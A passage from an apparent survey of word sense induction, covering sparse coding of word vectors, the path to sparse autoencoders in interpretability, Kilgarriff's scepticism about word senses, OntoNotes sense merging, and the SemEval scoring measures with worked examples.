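Arora and colleagues used 300-dimensional vectors for about 60,000 words, computed from a 3-billion-token copy of Wikipedia. They found that k = 5 and about 2,000 atoms worked best. If every word uses five atoms, each atom is shared by 150 words on average, so the program can't fit an atom to *tie* alone.

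They judged the number of atoms by running the program several times from different random starting points. Many atoms from one run had a very close match in another, and merging the duplicates from two runs left about as many atoms as before. They also removed about 100 atoms that seemed meaningless. The agreement between runs is evidence that the atoms reflect the word vectors rather than the starting point, but it doesn't show that 2,000 is the true number of topics in Wikipedia.

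### The atoms for *tie* and *spring*

Each atom below is represented by three of the words nearest to it:

| Atoms for *tie* | Atoms for *spring* |
|---|---|
| trousers, blouse, waistcoat | beginning, until, months |
| season, teams, winning | dampers, brakes, suspension |
| scoreline, goalless, equaliser | flower, flowers, flowering |
| wires, cables, wiring | creek, brook, river |
| operatic, soprano, mezzo | humid, winters, summers |

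Arora and colleagues say that the last atom or two for a word are often mistakes, as they are here. The opera atom doesn't match any ordinary meaning of *tie*. Two other atoms split the sporting sense, while fastening has no atom unless we count the one about wires. For *spring*, the program finds atoms for the metal coil and the source of a stream, several related to the season, and none for jumping. A word with two senses can still use five atoms, because each extra atom reduces the reconstruction error.

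The atoms are narrow as topics, with separate ones for jazz, rock, classical and country music, but they are too coarse as word senses, as Arora and colleagues acknowledge in the published version. An atom represents what a passage is about, so it can't separate two dictionary senses that occur in the same kind of text. Schütze's context vectors had the same limitation.

Arora and colleagues also applied sparse coding to the atoms themselves, representing each one with at most two of 200 broader atoms. The atom for biochemistry was roughly a combination of biology and chemistry. The same word vectors can therefore give a fine or a coarse set of topics, depending on the settings.

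To find example sentences for each sense, the program summarises a sentence by the three main directions among its word vectors and compares these with the target word's atoms. For *ring*, the seven best sentences included ones about an algebraic ring, a ringing phone, a wrestler's ring name and an emerald ring. WordNet didn't include the algebraic sense. The method works better for nouns than for other parts of speech. In a test that Arora and colleagues designed, it did about as well as non-native speakers of English at picking out a word's true senses.

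### How rare can a sense be?

We can estimate how rare a sense can be before sparse coding misses it. In the 80/20 example, the word's vector has a cosine of 0.24 with the rare sense. Among 2,000 random directions in 300 dimensions, the closest to the vector would have a cosine of about 0.2 with it, so a program that chose atoms only by their closeness to the vector could easily pick a wrong one.

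Sparse coding does better because it fits the atoms jointly. Once an atom accounts for the word's more common sense, subtracting that atom's contribution leaves only 0.2s₂, which points exactly towards the rare sense. Pantel and Lin's clustering by committee relies on the same kind of subtraction.

With real vectors, the remainder also contains anything the weighted sum of senses doesn't explain. Suppose this error is random and the weighted sum has a cosine of 0.9 with the real vector. If each sense's weight equals its share of the word's occurrences, a sense needs about 9% of them to stand out from the best accidental match among 2,000 atoms. With a cosine of 0.72, it needs about 16%. Under the preprint's logarithmic weights and a cosine of 0.9, less than 2% would be enough. These figures are rough because real errors aren't random and real atoms overlap, but they show that the choice between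 the two formulas matters for rare senses.

### Is this superposition?

In the abstracts of both versions, a word's senses "reside in linear superposition" within its vector. The preprint appeared six years before *Toy Models of Superposition*. The phrase means only that the word's vector is a weighted sum of its sense vectors. In interpretability, superposition also means that a model stores more features than it has dimensions.

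The atoms also fit this second meaning, since there are about 2,000 of them in 300 dimensions. By a bound that Ivanitskiy and colleagues use, at least one pair among 2,000 unit vectors in 300 dimensions must have an inner product of at least 0.053 in absolute value. This overlap is small, so there is plenty of room for extra directions. Ivanitskiy and colleagues cite the atoms for *tie* as evidence that superposition arises in real machine learning systems.

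The number of atoms is weak evidence by itself, because a program that has to return 2,000 directions in 300 dimensions will return overlapping ones whatever the data. Better evidence is that most atoms have a clear topic and many reappear when the program runs again.

The vector h in the three-feature example sums the features of a single input, whereas the vector for *tie* is a sum over the whole body of text. The vector for *tie* thus contains the garment sense and the sporting sense in the same proportions in every sentence. Work on word vectors therefore shows that a few hundred dimensions can hold thousands of meaningful directions and that sparse coding can recover many of them, but it doesn't show that the neurons of a language model combine features in the same way.

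### From word vectors to language models

Sparse coding of word vectors began before anyone used it to find senses. Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2015), in *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations*, wanted vectors whose individual dimensions people could understand. They minimised

Σ_i ‖x_i − Da_i‖² + λ‖a_i‖₁ + τ‖D‖²

where x_i is a word's original vector, D is the dictionary and a_i is the word's new vector. This is close to the loss of a sparse autoencoder. The last term keeps the dictionary vectors short, as the length limit on the decoder's columns does in a sparse autoencoder.

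The method turned vectors of 300 numbers into vectors of 3,000, more than 90% of which were zero. To test whether the new dimensions were easier to understand, people were shown four words that ranked high on a dimension and one that didn't belong. They picked the odd one out 71% of the time, compared with 57% for the original vectors. The new vectors also did better on average in tasks such as classifying text.

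Faruqui and colleagues did not discuss word senses and cited none of the clustering work on word sense induction. Their vectors were much less sparse than those of Arora and colleagues. Even with 91% zeros, a word has about 270 active dimensions, far too many to read as a list of senses. Arora and colleagues cite the earlier work and point out that it made no connection with polysemy.

Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021) applied the method to a language model in *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*. They cite both Faruqui and Arora, and start from the idea that a word vector is a sum of elementary meanings. In their example, the vector for *apple* is the sum of "fruit", "dessert", "organism", "mobile&IT" and a remainder. They proposed that the vectors inside a language model, which differ from one occurrence of a word to the next, are also sparse sums. They trained a single dictionary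 on the outputs of all 12 layers of BERT.

One of the dictionary vectors responds to *left*. At the input to the first layer, it is about as active when *left* is a verb as when it is not. The activations for the two cases diverge in layer 2 and are almost completely separate by layer 4. A simple classifier that uses only this vector's layer 4 activation identifies the verb with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 96.5%, compared with 96.3% for a version of BERT trained specifically to label parts of speech. So the model largely resolves this ambiguity in its first few layers, and sparse coding finds a direction that distinguishes the verb from other uses.

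But the test only separates verbs from other parts of speech, which is easier than separating senses. Yun and colleagues label the dictionary vector "leaving, exiting", but their examples of its strongest activations include a man who *left* everything to his son and a story that someone had *left* unfinished. An English dictionary would list these as different senses.

In 2023, two groups applied sparse autoencoders to language models. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues studied two small Pythia models in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. They cite Yun and colleagues but not Arora or Faruqui, so their connection to the work on word senses is indirect. They say an earlier report on sparse autoencoders by Sharkey and colleagues motivated their work, and they trace the mathematics to Olshausen and Field's 1997 work on vision.

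The autoencoders' latents scored better on an automated test of interpretability than the model's own coordinates did, although the advantage almost disappeared in the last layer. The autoencoders also lost information. Replacing the activations in layer 2 of the smaller model with the autoencoder's reconstructions raised perplexity from 25 to 40.

Bricken and colleagues cite Faruqui, Arora and Yun as forerunners. They also cite Subramanian and colleagues, who had already used a sparse autoencoder on word vectors. Researchers therefore used both the general method and its sparse autoencoder form on word vectors before applying them to the activations of language models.

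### What changed

The most important change is that each vector now represents one occurrence of a word. A rare sense of *bank* contributes only a small part of the word's single vector, but in a sentence that uses that sense, the model can compute a vector in which it dominates, as BERT does for *left*. Rarity still matters when training the autoencoder, because a sense that appears in few training vectors contributes little to the total loss, so giving it a latent reduces the loss only slightly.

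Sparse autoencoders also changed how the weights are found. Arora et al. and Yun et al. solved an optimisation problem for each vector, which took Yun et al. up to 1,000 steps. A sparse autoencoder learns an encoder that computes all the weights in one pass. Cunningham et al. could train one on millions of activation vectors in under an hour on a single graphics processor.

The drawback is that the encoder, like the ReLU readout in the three-feature example, can't subtract the dominant sense and then look at what remains. On the 80/20 word vector, an encoder that only measures the vector's cosine with each atom would have to distinguish the rare sense's 0.24 from accidental cosines of up to about 0.2. An encoder whose directions differ from the decoder's can avoid some of this interference, but Cunningham and colleagues used the same directions for both in most of their work.

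Dictionaries also became much larger. Arora and colleagues had about seven atoms per dimension, while Bricken and colleagues were able to use up to 256 latents per neuron because they had billions of activation vectors. With only 60,000 word vectors, a dictionary of 131,072 atoms could give every word its own atom and reconstruct the vectors perfectly without revealing anything about the words' senses.

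## How many senses does a word have?

Dictionaries often disagree about how many senses a word has. In *I don't believe in word senses*, Kilgarriff (1997) compared four dictionaries for learners of English and found words that their editors had divided into senses differently, such as *bean*, which can mean a plant or a food, and *charming*, which can describe a cottage or a host. He argued that there is no correct number of senses for the editors to find.

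### The argument against word senses

Kilgarriff's title quotes Sue Atkins, a lexicographer who made the remark at a workshop in 1994. He begins by arguing that if word senses exist, there should be some way to tell whether two uses of a word share one. He examined the criteria that linguists and psychologists had proposed and concluded that none of them settles the unclear cases.

One of the better criteria is the crossed-readings test. "Mary arrived with a pike and so did Agnes" can mean that both women brought a fish or that both brought a weapon, but not that they brought one of each, so *pike* is ambiguous. "Tom raised his hand and so did Dick" is true even if Tom raised his left hand and Dick his right, so *hand* has one general meaning that covers both. But people have no firm intuition about whether "Ellen bought some beans and so did Harry" can mean that Ellen bought plants and Harry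 bought food, so the test doesn't settle the kind of case it was meant for. It also fails when two uses need different grammar, as with *eat* in "John ate the apple" and "John ate".

Psychologists have found that people who have just heard *bank* recognise both *river* and *money* faster than unrelated words. If the context favours one meaning, the advantage for the other disappears within about a fifth of a second. Kilgarriff describes a 1992 study in which Williams looked for the same pattern in *firm*, which can mean "solid" or "strict". People were still faster to recognise *solid* when the context favoured "strict", but they were no faster to recognise *strict* when it favoured "solid". The two meanings therefore don't behave like separate entries in memory, and the results varied too much between words and people to show how many senses a word has.

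Kilgarriff bases his account on what lexicographers do. They collect many examples of a word in use, sort them into clusters by similarity, work out what unites each cluster, and write a definition. The examples are the basic data, and a sense is a summary of one cluster. Schütze's program does something close to this with context vectors. But examples can be similar in many ways, and which similarities matter depends on what the clusters are for. Kilgarriff concludes that without a purpose for the clustering, "word senses do not exist".

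Different tasks require different sense distinctions. A translator into French has to divide *river* into *fleuve*, a river that flows into the sea, and *rivière*, one that flows into another river. An English dictionary doesn't need this distinction. A program that reads text aloud has to distinguish the *bow* of a ship from the *bow* that shoots arrows, because they are pronounced differently, but it doesn't need to distinguish the two senses of *bank*.

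### Do some divisions serve every purpose?

Homonyms such as *pike* seem to have separate senses whatever anyone's purpose, because the fish and the weapon are different things. Kilgarriff accepts that the division is clear and calls such words a "limiting case". Almost anyone who cares what a sentence about a pike means will need to know which kind it is. The program that reads text aloud doesn't need to know, so strictly speaking the division still depends on a purpose. But that makes little practical difference if every purpose that involves meaning requires the same division. The dispute is then about how many words are like *pike*.

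In *Making Sense About Sense*, Ide and Wilks (2006) think that language-processing programs mostly need sense divisions about this coarse. They add that some senses with a shared origin are as distinct as homonyms, so a word's history doesn't determine which divisions are useful. A coarse list might still serve most programs, though not one that translates *river* into French.

Wilks had earlier defended word senses in *Is Word Sense Disambiguation just one more NLP task?* He argued that trained people can label senses fairly consistently. In his view, Kilgarriff's evidence showed only that most words have some contexts in which people can't choose a sense, which doesn't mean they usually fail. On vagueness, he argued that any program that assigns senses needs a threshold for choosing between them, and researchers can adjust it until the results look right.

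This is a good defence of disambiguation as a task. It is a weaker defence of the idea that each word has a correct list of senses, because Wilks also says people can label the same text consistently with different lists. If two lists both work, we can't use consistent labelling to decide which is correct. Wilks also notes that researchers don't generally accept that one dictionary's senses can be matched to another's.

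### Predictable meanings and chains of uses

Some meanings of a word follow from others by a rule, a pattern linguists call regular polysemy. *Chicken*, *lamb* and *salmon* can each mean an animal or its meat, so someone who hears for the first time that a restaurant serves crocodile will understand at once that this means the meat. The name of a product can also mean the part of a shop that sells it, as when an employee moves from handbags to gifts. *Newspaper* can mean a copy or the company that publishes it.

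Regular polysemy makes senses hard to count. If a dictionary listed every meaning that a rule allows, its entries would grow almost without limit, but if it listed none, it would leave out the very common meat sense of *chicken*. Some linguists have proposed storing the rules instead of the extra senses. Wilks replies that the rules still produce a list of senses and are only a shorter way of writing it down.

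According to Kilgarriff, a use becomes a dictionary sense if it is frequent enough and if readers couldn't easily work it out from the word's other uses. Both conditions are matters of degree, and each dictionary sets its own thresholds. He illustrates this with *handbag*, which occurs 715 times in the British National Corpus, counting its plural and verb forms. About 97% of the uses refer to an ordinary bag. The rest include several that developed step by step:

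- Journalists wrote of Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, hitting institutions with her handbag.
- Other writers treated handbags as weapons, especially those of old ladies, and *handbag* became a verb for an attack.
- A football manager described a scuffle between players as "handbags at 10 paces", as if it were a duel.
- Separately, people mocked groups of women who danced around their handbags in discos, and in about 1990 *handbag* became the name of a type of dance music.

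Each step is easy to follow, but a scuffle between footballers has no obvious connection with a type of dance music. This process is called sense extension. A new use is related to an existing one and may then lead to further uses. A general dictionary can leave out the music sense because it is so rare, but a dictionary of 1990s music journalism would need to include it.

Chains also cause trouble for clustering, because A can be similar to B and B to C without A being similar to C. McCarthy, Apidianaki and Erk (2016), in *Word Sense Clustering and Clusterability*, give an example with the noun *post*. They used substitutes that people had suggested for the word in different sentences:

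| Use of *post* | Substitutes |
|---|---|
| a date stamped on a letter | mail, postal service, date, post office |
| something received in the post | mail, mail carrier |
| a message on a website | message, electronic mail, mail, announcement, electronic bulletin |

Their program links two sentences if they share a substitute and fewer than seven substitutes appear in only one of the two lists. The first and second sentences differ in four substitutes, and the second and third in five, so it links both pairs. The first and third differ in seven, so it doesn't link them. If a chain of links is enough to put sentences in the same group, all three form one group. If every sentence in a group must be linked to every other, there are two groups, and the second sentence belongs to both. The same data therefore give one sense or two, depending on the grouping rule.

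### The senses of *law*

In WordNet, the four most frequent senses of *law* are roughly these:

1. the body of rules that an authority imposes
2. a legal document that sets out rules for some activity
3. rules of conduct that are inherent in human nature and bind society
4. a general statement about what regularly happens in nature

In "the law of gravity", *law* clearly has sense 4. But in "the law forbids smoking in restaurants", it could mean the whole body of rules or the particular act that contains the ban. In "murder is against the law", sense 3 is possible too. Jurgens and Stevens (2011) point out in *Measuring the Impact of Sense Similarity on Word Sense Induction* that these senses are interchangeable in some contexts.

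Jurgens and Stevens also measured how similar senses can become before induction programs confuse them. They built about 5,000 pseudowords whose two parts ranged from unrelated to very similar, unlike the parts of Schütze's. For example, they combined *laws* with *interests* in one pseudoword (similarity 0.18) and with *legislation* in another (0.56). They then tested 20 programs, which combined each of four clustering algorithms with each of five kinds of context information.

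Most of the programs became noticeably less accurate as soon as the similarity rose above zero. Clustering by committee, Pantel and Lin's method, did well with most kinds of context information, but it often produced more than 200 clusters for a pseudoword made from two words. The scoring did not penalize this, because each cluster counted as whichever of the two words was more common in it. A program can separate similar meanings fairly well without giving a useful estimate of how many there are.

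### Merging senses until annotators agree

People have trouble with fine senses too. *Number or Nuance*, by Brown, Rood and Palmer, reports that two annotators labeling the same text with WordNet senses typically choose the same sense only about 70% of the time. This disagreement limits any program that learns from their labels or is scored against them.

OntoNotes, a large collection of annotated text, deals with the problem by merging senses. Hovy, Marcus and colleagues (2006) describe the procedure in *OntoNotes*. Linguists arrange a word's WordNet senses in a tree, with broad distinctions near the root and fine ones at the tips, and merge the senses under some of the branches. Two annotators then use the merged senses to label 50 sentences. If they agree on fewer than 90%, the linguists revise the groups and try again. Brown and colleagues report that after a second revision, the project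 uses the groups even if agreement is still below 90%.

The verb *drive* has 22 senses in WordNet, which OntoNotes merges into broader groups. One group covers driving a truck, driving to school and working as a taxi driver. Another covers driving someone mad, driving back invaders and driving a nail into something, all of which involve forcing something into a position or state. A third is for hitting a golf ball. Merging loses the distinction between driving a nail and driving someone mad, but it at least tripled the speed of annotation. A disambiguation program trained on merged verb senses also reached 86.3% accuracy, about ten points higher than with the fine-grained senses.

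An invented example shows how merging senses affects agreement. Suppose two annotators label 100 sentences containing *law* with three of the senses above. The rows show the first annotator's choices and the columns show the second's.

| | Body of rules | Legal document | Law of nature |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Body of rules** | 30 | 14 | 1 |
| **Legal document** | 14 | 20 | 1 |
| **Law of nature** | 1 | 1 | 18 |

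They agree on 30 + 20 + 18 = 68 sentences. Merging the first two senses turns 28 disagreements into agreements and raises agreement to 96%. Merging senses can never lower agreement, which reaches 100% when only one sense is left. So high agreement alone can't show that a list has the right granularity.

Researchers can partly correct for this with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement we would expect if both annotators chose labels at random, but as often as they actually used each one. With three senses, p_e is 0.45² + 0.35² + 0.20² = 0.365, so κ is 0.50. Merging the body of rules with the legal document raises κ to 0.88. Merging the legal document with the law of nature raises the raw agreement slightly, to 70%, but lowers κ to 0.39. Kappa therefore favours merging the senses that annotators actually confuse.

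A translator into French might still want to merge a different pair of senses of "law", because French uses *loi* for both an act of parliament and a law of physics, but often *droit* for the body of rules. Annotator agreement shows which distinctions people can make reliably from a given list, but the translator needs to know which ones affect the choice of a French word.

Annotators might disagree about WordNet senses because the distinctions are too fine or because the lists are too long. Brown and colleagues tested both explanations with 40 verbs, using about 70 sentences for each. The verbs had an average of 14.6 senses in WordNet and 6.2 in OntoNotes. Agreement was 56% with the WordNet senses and 91% with the OntoNotes senses.

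They then took sentences that all used the same OntoNotes sense. One pair of annotators chose from only the WordNet senses which that sense combined, an average of 5.6, and another pair chose from the full WordNet list. Agreement was 53% with the short list and 59% with the full one, which was not a statistically significant difference. Removing the clearly wrong options didn't help, so the annotators were struggling to tell closely related senses apart. For the verb *control*, for example, WordNet separates exercising power over something from handling it and causing it to function. OntoNotes reduces the verb's eight WordNet senses to two, one of which is about checking something against a standard.

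The 91% agreement is less informative than the other figures because the linguists had revised the OntoNotes senses to reach about that level, whereas the WordNet senses were not designed to produce low agreement. The results support Wilks's view that trained people can label senses consistently only when the senses are fairly broad.

### Do a word's uses divide at all?

For some words, repeated regrouping doesn't produce senses that annotators can apply reliably. McCarthy and colleagues suggest that words lie on a scale from those like *crane*, which means a bird or a machine, to those like *thing*, whose meaning depends almost entirely on the context. The verb *paint* is in between, since painting a portrait, a mural and a kitchen wall are different but related activities. Before dividing a word's uses into senses, we can therefore ask how easily they divide, which McCarthy and colleagues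 call the word's clusterability.

They studied 45 words in ten sentences each. People had suggested English substitutes for the word in every sentence, and others had suggested Spanish translations. The program turned each sentence into a vector that counts how many people gave each substitute, and used links like those in the *post* example to choose the number of groups, k. It then ran k-means clustering and calculated several measures of how well the groups fit, including these two:

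separability = L(k) / L(k − 1)

variance ratio = B / W

L(k) is the smallest total squared distance between the vectors and the centres of k groups. W is the average squared distance from a vector to the centre of its own group, and B is the average squared distance from the group centres to the centre of all the data, weighted by group size. Word uses that divide easily into groups have low separability, despite the name, and a high variance ratio.

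For the first six *bank* sentences in the earlier clustering example, the total is 117.5 with one group, 23.75 with two, 2.5 with three and 1.5 with four. Separability is therefore 0.20 for two groups, 0.11 for three and 0.60 for four. Adding the second and third groups greatly improves the fit, while adding the fourth helps much less. Separability is more informative than the total alone, but it can't determine the number of groups by itself, because it also eventually reaches zero.

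McCarthy and colleagues checked the measures against ratings from people who had compared pairs of the same sentences. The raters scored the word's two uses from 1 (completely different meanings) to 5 (the same meaning). If a word's uses divide cleanly, most ratings should be 1 or 5. The verb *fire* and the adjective *solid* differ in how cleanly their uses divide. The program found two groups for each word. The figures below use the English substitutes.

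| | *fire* | *solid* |
|---|---|---|
| Separability | 0.12 | 0.58 |
| Variance ratio | 7.18 | 0.71 |
| Ratings of 2, 3 or 4 | 17% | 63% |
| Correlation between raters | 0.93 | 0.49 |

For *fire*, the English and Spanish substitutes gave exactly the same two groups, one about shooting and one about dismissing employees. For *solid*, the English substitutes separated three sentences from the other seven, while the Spanish substitutes separated only one, which was not among those three.

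Across the whole set, words with higher separability tended to have more ratings in the middle of the scale, with an average rank correlation of 0.57. The correlation for the variance ratio was −0.48, also in the expected direction. The two results are not entirely independent, because when there are two groups, the variance ratio equals 1/separability − 1, so both measures rank the words identically. Several individual tests also involved too few words to be statistically significant.

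The number of groups alone did not predict how cleanly a word's uses divided. *Post* has four groups but only 22% of its ratings in the middle, while *work* has two groups and 64% of its ratings in the middle. Similarly, annotators in Brown and colleagues' experiment did no better with fewer senses if the senses were still close together.

The study gives a best case, because people supplied the substitutes. A program that had to generate its own would probably have noisier data. A single score for a word can also hide that some of its meanings are distinct while others overlap, as with *law*. But the measures require only a set of vectors, so interpretability researchers could apply them to the contexts in which a neuron fires before trying to sort those contexts into groups.

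### Language models and granularity

Some words have only one sense. Mosolova and colleagues argue that the standard tests of word sense induction contain too many ambiguous words, so a program that always finds several senses can do well. Their own test uses a more natural mix of words from SemCor, a collection of texts that people labelled with WordNet senses.

On this test, neither the specialised induction programs nor the language models beat the rule of assigning one sense to every word. When prompted to group sentences, the language models sometimes produced a request for a list of senses, which the task is not supposed to require.

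The programs' groups may still be right for some purposes. The labels come from WordNet, and Mosolova and colleagues acknowledge that their test keeps the bias of a predefined list. A program could divide the uses of *law* exactly as an OntoNotes linguist or a French translator would and still lose points for dividing them more or less finely than WordNet does.

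## Why was it so hard to score induced senses?

Even if everyone accepted the same list of senses, induction programs would still be hard to score. A program's clusters have no names, so the scorer has to compare two ways of dividing the same sentences and score how well they match. Since 2007, computational linguists have done this in shared tasks at SemEval, a series of workshops whose organisers give every team the same texts and score the results. They changed the measures several times, because each one gave a high score to some way of grouping sentences without regard to meaning.

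### Matching each sense to a cluster

*Semeval-2007 Task 02* (Agirre and Soroa, 2007) describes the first of these tasks. The teams received about 27,000 occurrences of 100 words from the *Wall Street Journal*. Annotators had labelled these occurrences with OntoNotes senses. The organisers evaluated five induction programs, including one of their own.

One of the two main measures was a cluster F-score. For a sense s and a cluster c, precision is the share of the cluster that has the sense, and recall is the share of the sense's occurrences that are in the cluster. The F-score is their harmonic mean, an average that stays low if either number is low. It works out as

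F(s, c) = 2n(s, c) / (n(s) + n(c))

where n(s, c) is the number of occurrences that the sense and the cluster share. Each sense gets the F-score of its best cluster, and the final score is the average over the senses, weighted by their size.

No program did better than putting all of a word's occurrences in one cluster, which scored 78.9%. The best program scored 78.7% and made an average of only 1.32 clusters per word. A single cluster does well because most words have a dominant sense. In the test sentences, nearly 80% of occurrences had their word's most frequent sense.

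Manandhar and Klapaftis (2009), in *SemEval-2010 Task 14*, point out another fault in the F-score. Suppose a word has three senses with 700 occurrences each, and a program returns three clusters of 700. In one answer, each cluster has 500 occurrences of one sense and 100 of each of the others. In another, each has 500 of one sense, 200 of a second and none of the third. The second answer is tidier, but both score 0.714, because the F-score depends only on the best match for each sense and not on the makeup of the rest of the cluster.

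### Translating clusters into dictionary senses

The other measure in 2007 scored the induced clusters on a disambiguation task. The organisers used part of the labelled data to estimate P(sense | cluster), the probability of each sense given the cluster. They then gave each test occurrence the most probable sense for its cluster and counted how many were correct. This is called supervised evaluation because it uses the annotators' labels to interpret the clusters.

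The ranking changed a great deal, and the program that came fourth of the five by F-score came first, with 81.6%. The most-frequent-sense baseline, which always chooses the word's most frequent sense in the labelled part, scored 78.7%. Here it is equivalent to using a single cluster.

Ted Pedersen, whose own program was in the competition, then tried assigning occurrences to clusters at random. Pedersen (2007), in *random baselines on supervised evaluation*, reported that two random clusters per word scored 78.9% on the supervised measure, slightly above the baseline, although their F-score was only 59.7%. He asked what the supervised measure was measuring. The organisers replied that both random clusters usually contain mostly the word's main sense, so the mapping assigns both to that sense. In their own run, two random clusters scored 78.6%. With 1,000 random clusters, the score fell to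 31.8% because many clusters in the test sentences never occurred in the sentences used for the mapping.

Pedersen also described an extreme case in which every occurrence has its own sense. A program that put each occurrence in its own cluster would be exactly right, but it would score zero, because none of the test clusters would have appeared in the data used to build the mapping.

Scores also depended on how the sentences were split between mapping and testing. The official test sentences came from different sections of the newspaper than the mapping sentences. When the organisers split the data at random instead, the program in last place rose to second, and all five programs beat the most-frequent-sense baseline.

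### V-measure and paired F-score

The next task, *SemEval-2010 Task 14* (Manandhar, Klapaftis and colleagues, 2010), kept the supervised evaluation, averaging scores over five random splits, and replaced the cluster F-score with two other measures. The test data had 8,915 occurrences of 100 words, and each word had an average of 3.79 OntoNotes senses.

V-measure uses entropy, which expresses how uncertain we are about something. If the senses of a word have shares p₁, p₂, …, the entropy of its senses is

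H(S) = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

This is zero if the word has only one sense, and highest when all its senses are equally common. H(S | K) is the average uncertainty about an occurrence's sense that remains once we know its cluster. V-measure combines two numbers:

homogeneity h = 1 − H(S | K) / H(S)

completeness c = 1 − H(K | S) / H(K)

V = 2hc / (h + c)

Homogeneity is 1 if each cluster contains only one sense. Completeness is 1 if all occurrences of each sense are in the same cluster.

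Paired F-score is based on pairs of occurrences. Precision is the fraction of pairs in the program's clusters that have the same sense. Recall is the fraction of same-sense pairs that the program put together. The score is again the harmonic mean of the two.

Manandhar and colleagues illustrate the measures with a word that has 181 occurrences and three senses, which a program has divided into four clusters:

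| | Sense 1 | Sense 2 | Sense 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster 1 | 10 | 10 | 15 | 35 |
| Cluster 2 | 20 | 50 | 0 | 70 |
| Cluster 3 | 1 | 10 | 60 | 71 |
| Cluster 4 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Total | 36 | 70 | 75 | 181 |

With natural logarithms, H(S) is 1.054 and H(S | K) is 0.628, so homogeneity is 1 − 0.628/1.054 = 0.40. H(K) is 1.151 and H(K | S) is 0.725, so completeness is 0.37. V-measure is therefore 0.39.

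A group of n occurrences contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs. The clusters contain 5,505 pairs, the senses contain 5,820, and 3,435 pairs share both a cluster and a sense. Precision is 3,435/5,505 = 0.62, recall is 3,435/5,820 = 0.59, and the paired F-score is 0.61.

In the supervised evaluation, cluster 4 would stand for sense 1, cluster 2 for sense 2, and clusters 1 and 3 for sense 3. If new occurrences were distributed as in the table, 130 out of 181 (72%) would get the right sense, compared with 41% if the program always chose sense 3. But it would recognise only 5 of the 36 occurrences of sense 1, because most of the others are in clusters where another sense is more common.

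### Two useless answers

For the same word, we can score two answers that ignore context. One puts all 181 occurrences in a single cluster, and the other gives each occurrence its own cluster.

| | The program's four clusters | One cluster | One cluster per occurrence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster F-score (2007) | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.03 |
| V-measure (2010) | 0.39 | 0 | 0.34 |
| Paired F-score (2010) | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0 |

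Giving each occurrence its own cluster means that every cluster contains only one sense, so homogeneity is 1. Completeness is above zero, even though this answer splits every sense into as many clusters as possible, because completeness is zero only when knowing an occurrence's sense doesn't help predict its cluster. Here it narrows the choice from 181 clusters to at most 75, so completeness is 1.054/log 181 = 0.20, and V-measure is 0.34. With ten times as many occurrences in the same proportions, this useless answer would still have a V-measure of 0.25.

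A single cluster keeps every same-sense pair together, so its paired recall is 1. Its precision is 5,820/16,290, or 0.36, which gives an F-score of 0.53. Precision would be higher for a word with a more dominant sense.

Putting each occurrence in its own cluster would also have beaten every program in the competition on V-measure. It would have scored 31.7%, while the best program, Jurgens and Stevens's Hermit, scored 16.2% with an average of 10.8 clusters per word. Manandhar and Klapaftis had already found the same problem when they rescored the 2007 programs with V-measure. One cluster per occurrence scored 21.6%, and the best program scored 16.5%.

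Manandhar and colleagues added the paired F-score to counter this bias, but no program beat the 63.5% achieved by putting all of a word's occurrences in one cluster. The closest program scored 63.3%, but it averaged only 1.02 clusters per word and its V-measure was zero. Hermit scored 26.7%, below the 31.9% for assigning occurrences to four clusters at random.

Pedersen (2010), in *Duluth-WSI*, tested random clusters again and argued that a measure should at least give them clearly low scores. V-measure instead rose steadily with the number of random clusters, reaching 23.2% at 50 per word, well above Hermit's score, but their paired F-score was 2.3%. Supervised evaluation barely separated good answers from bad ones. The best program scored 62.4%, the most-frequent-sense baseline 58.7% and two random clusters 58.5%. The mapping usually produced only about 1.5 senses per word, however many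 clusters a program made.

Sanjeev Arora and colleagues encountered the conflict between the two 2010 measures when they tested their atoms of discourse on this task. They used the atoms to compute a vector for each occurrence, then grouped the vectors into two to five clusters with k-means. The table compares their percentage scores with Pedersen's for the same number of random clusters.

| Clusters | V-measure, Arora | V-measure, random | Paired F, Arora | Paired F, random |
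|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.1 | 2.3 | 58.55 | 47.8 |
| 3 | 7.4 | 3.6 | 55.75 | 38.4 |
| 4 | 9.9 | 4.4 | 51.85 | 31.9 |
| 5 | 11.5 | 5.3 | 46.38 | 27.6 |

Only the number of clusters changes from row to row, yet V-measure almost doubles while the paired F-score falls by 12 points. Five clusters scores best on V-measure and worst on paired F-score. Arora and colleagues conclude that a fair evaluation has to report both. Comparing their method with random clusters is more informative than either score alone. The method does clearly better than chance on both measures at every number of clusters.

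### Correcting for chance

We can build this comparison into the measure itself:

adjusted score = (score − expected score) / (maximum score − expected score)

The expected score is the average for random clusters of the same sizes as the program's. The adjusted Rand index applies this correction to pairs, so both useless answers score zero. In the example with 181 occurrences, the program's clusters share 3,435 pairs with the senses, and random clusters of the same sizes would share about 1,967. Taking the average of the two pair totals, 5,505 and 5,820, as the maximum, the index is (3,435 − 1,967)/(5,662.5 − 1,967) = 0.40.

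The same correction works for mutual information, H(S) − H(S | K), which is how much knowing the cluster reduces our uncertainty about the sense. V-measure equals twice the mutual information divided by H(S) + H(K), so its bias comes from the mutual information that random clusters have by chance. After adjustment, putting each occurrence in its own cluster scores zero instead of 0.34, while the program's score hardly changes, from 0.39 to about 0.38.

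Pedersen (2013), in *Duluth*, objects that the adjusted Rand index treats a single cluster as no better than random ones. He thinks a single cluster is often useful, because many words nearly always have the same sense. It would serve someone who has to guess the sense of each occurrence, but a lexicographer looking for a word's other senses would learn nothing from it. The index's correction for chance also doesn't help a program whose senses are sensible but finer or coarser than the annotators'.

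### Other repairs

Part of V-measure's bias comes from estimating entropy on small samples. Li, Titov and Sporleder (2014), in *Improved Estimation of Entropy for Evaluation of Word Sense Induction*, argue that the standard estimates are heavily biased and that the bias depends on the number of clusters and the sample size. Suppose a word has two equally common senses and a program sorts its occurrences into clusters at random. A cluster of two occurrences has a 50% chance of containing only one sense, while a cluster of ten has a chance of about 0.2%, so many small clusters look pure by accident. A better estimator can reduce this error, but it can't determine how to weigh homogeneity against completeness.

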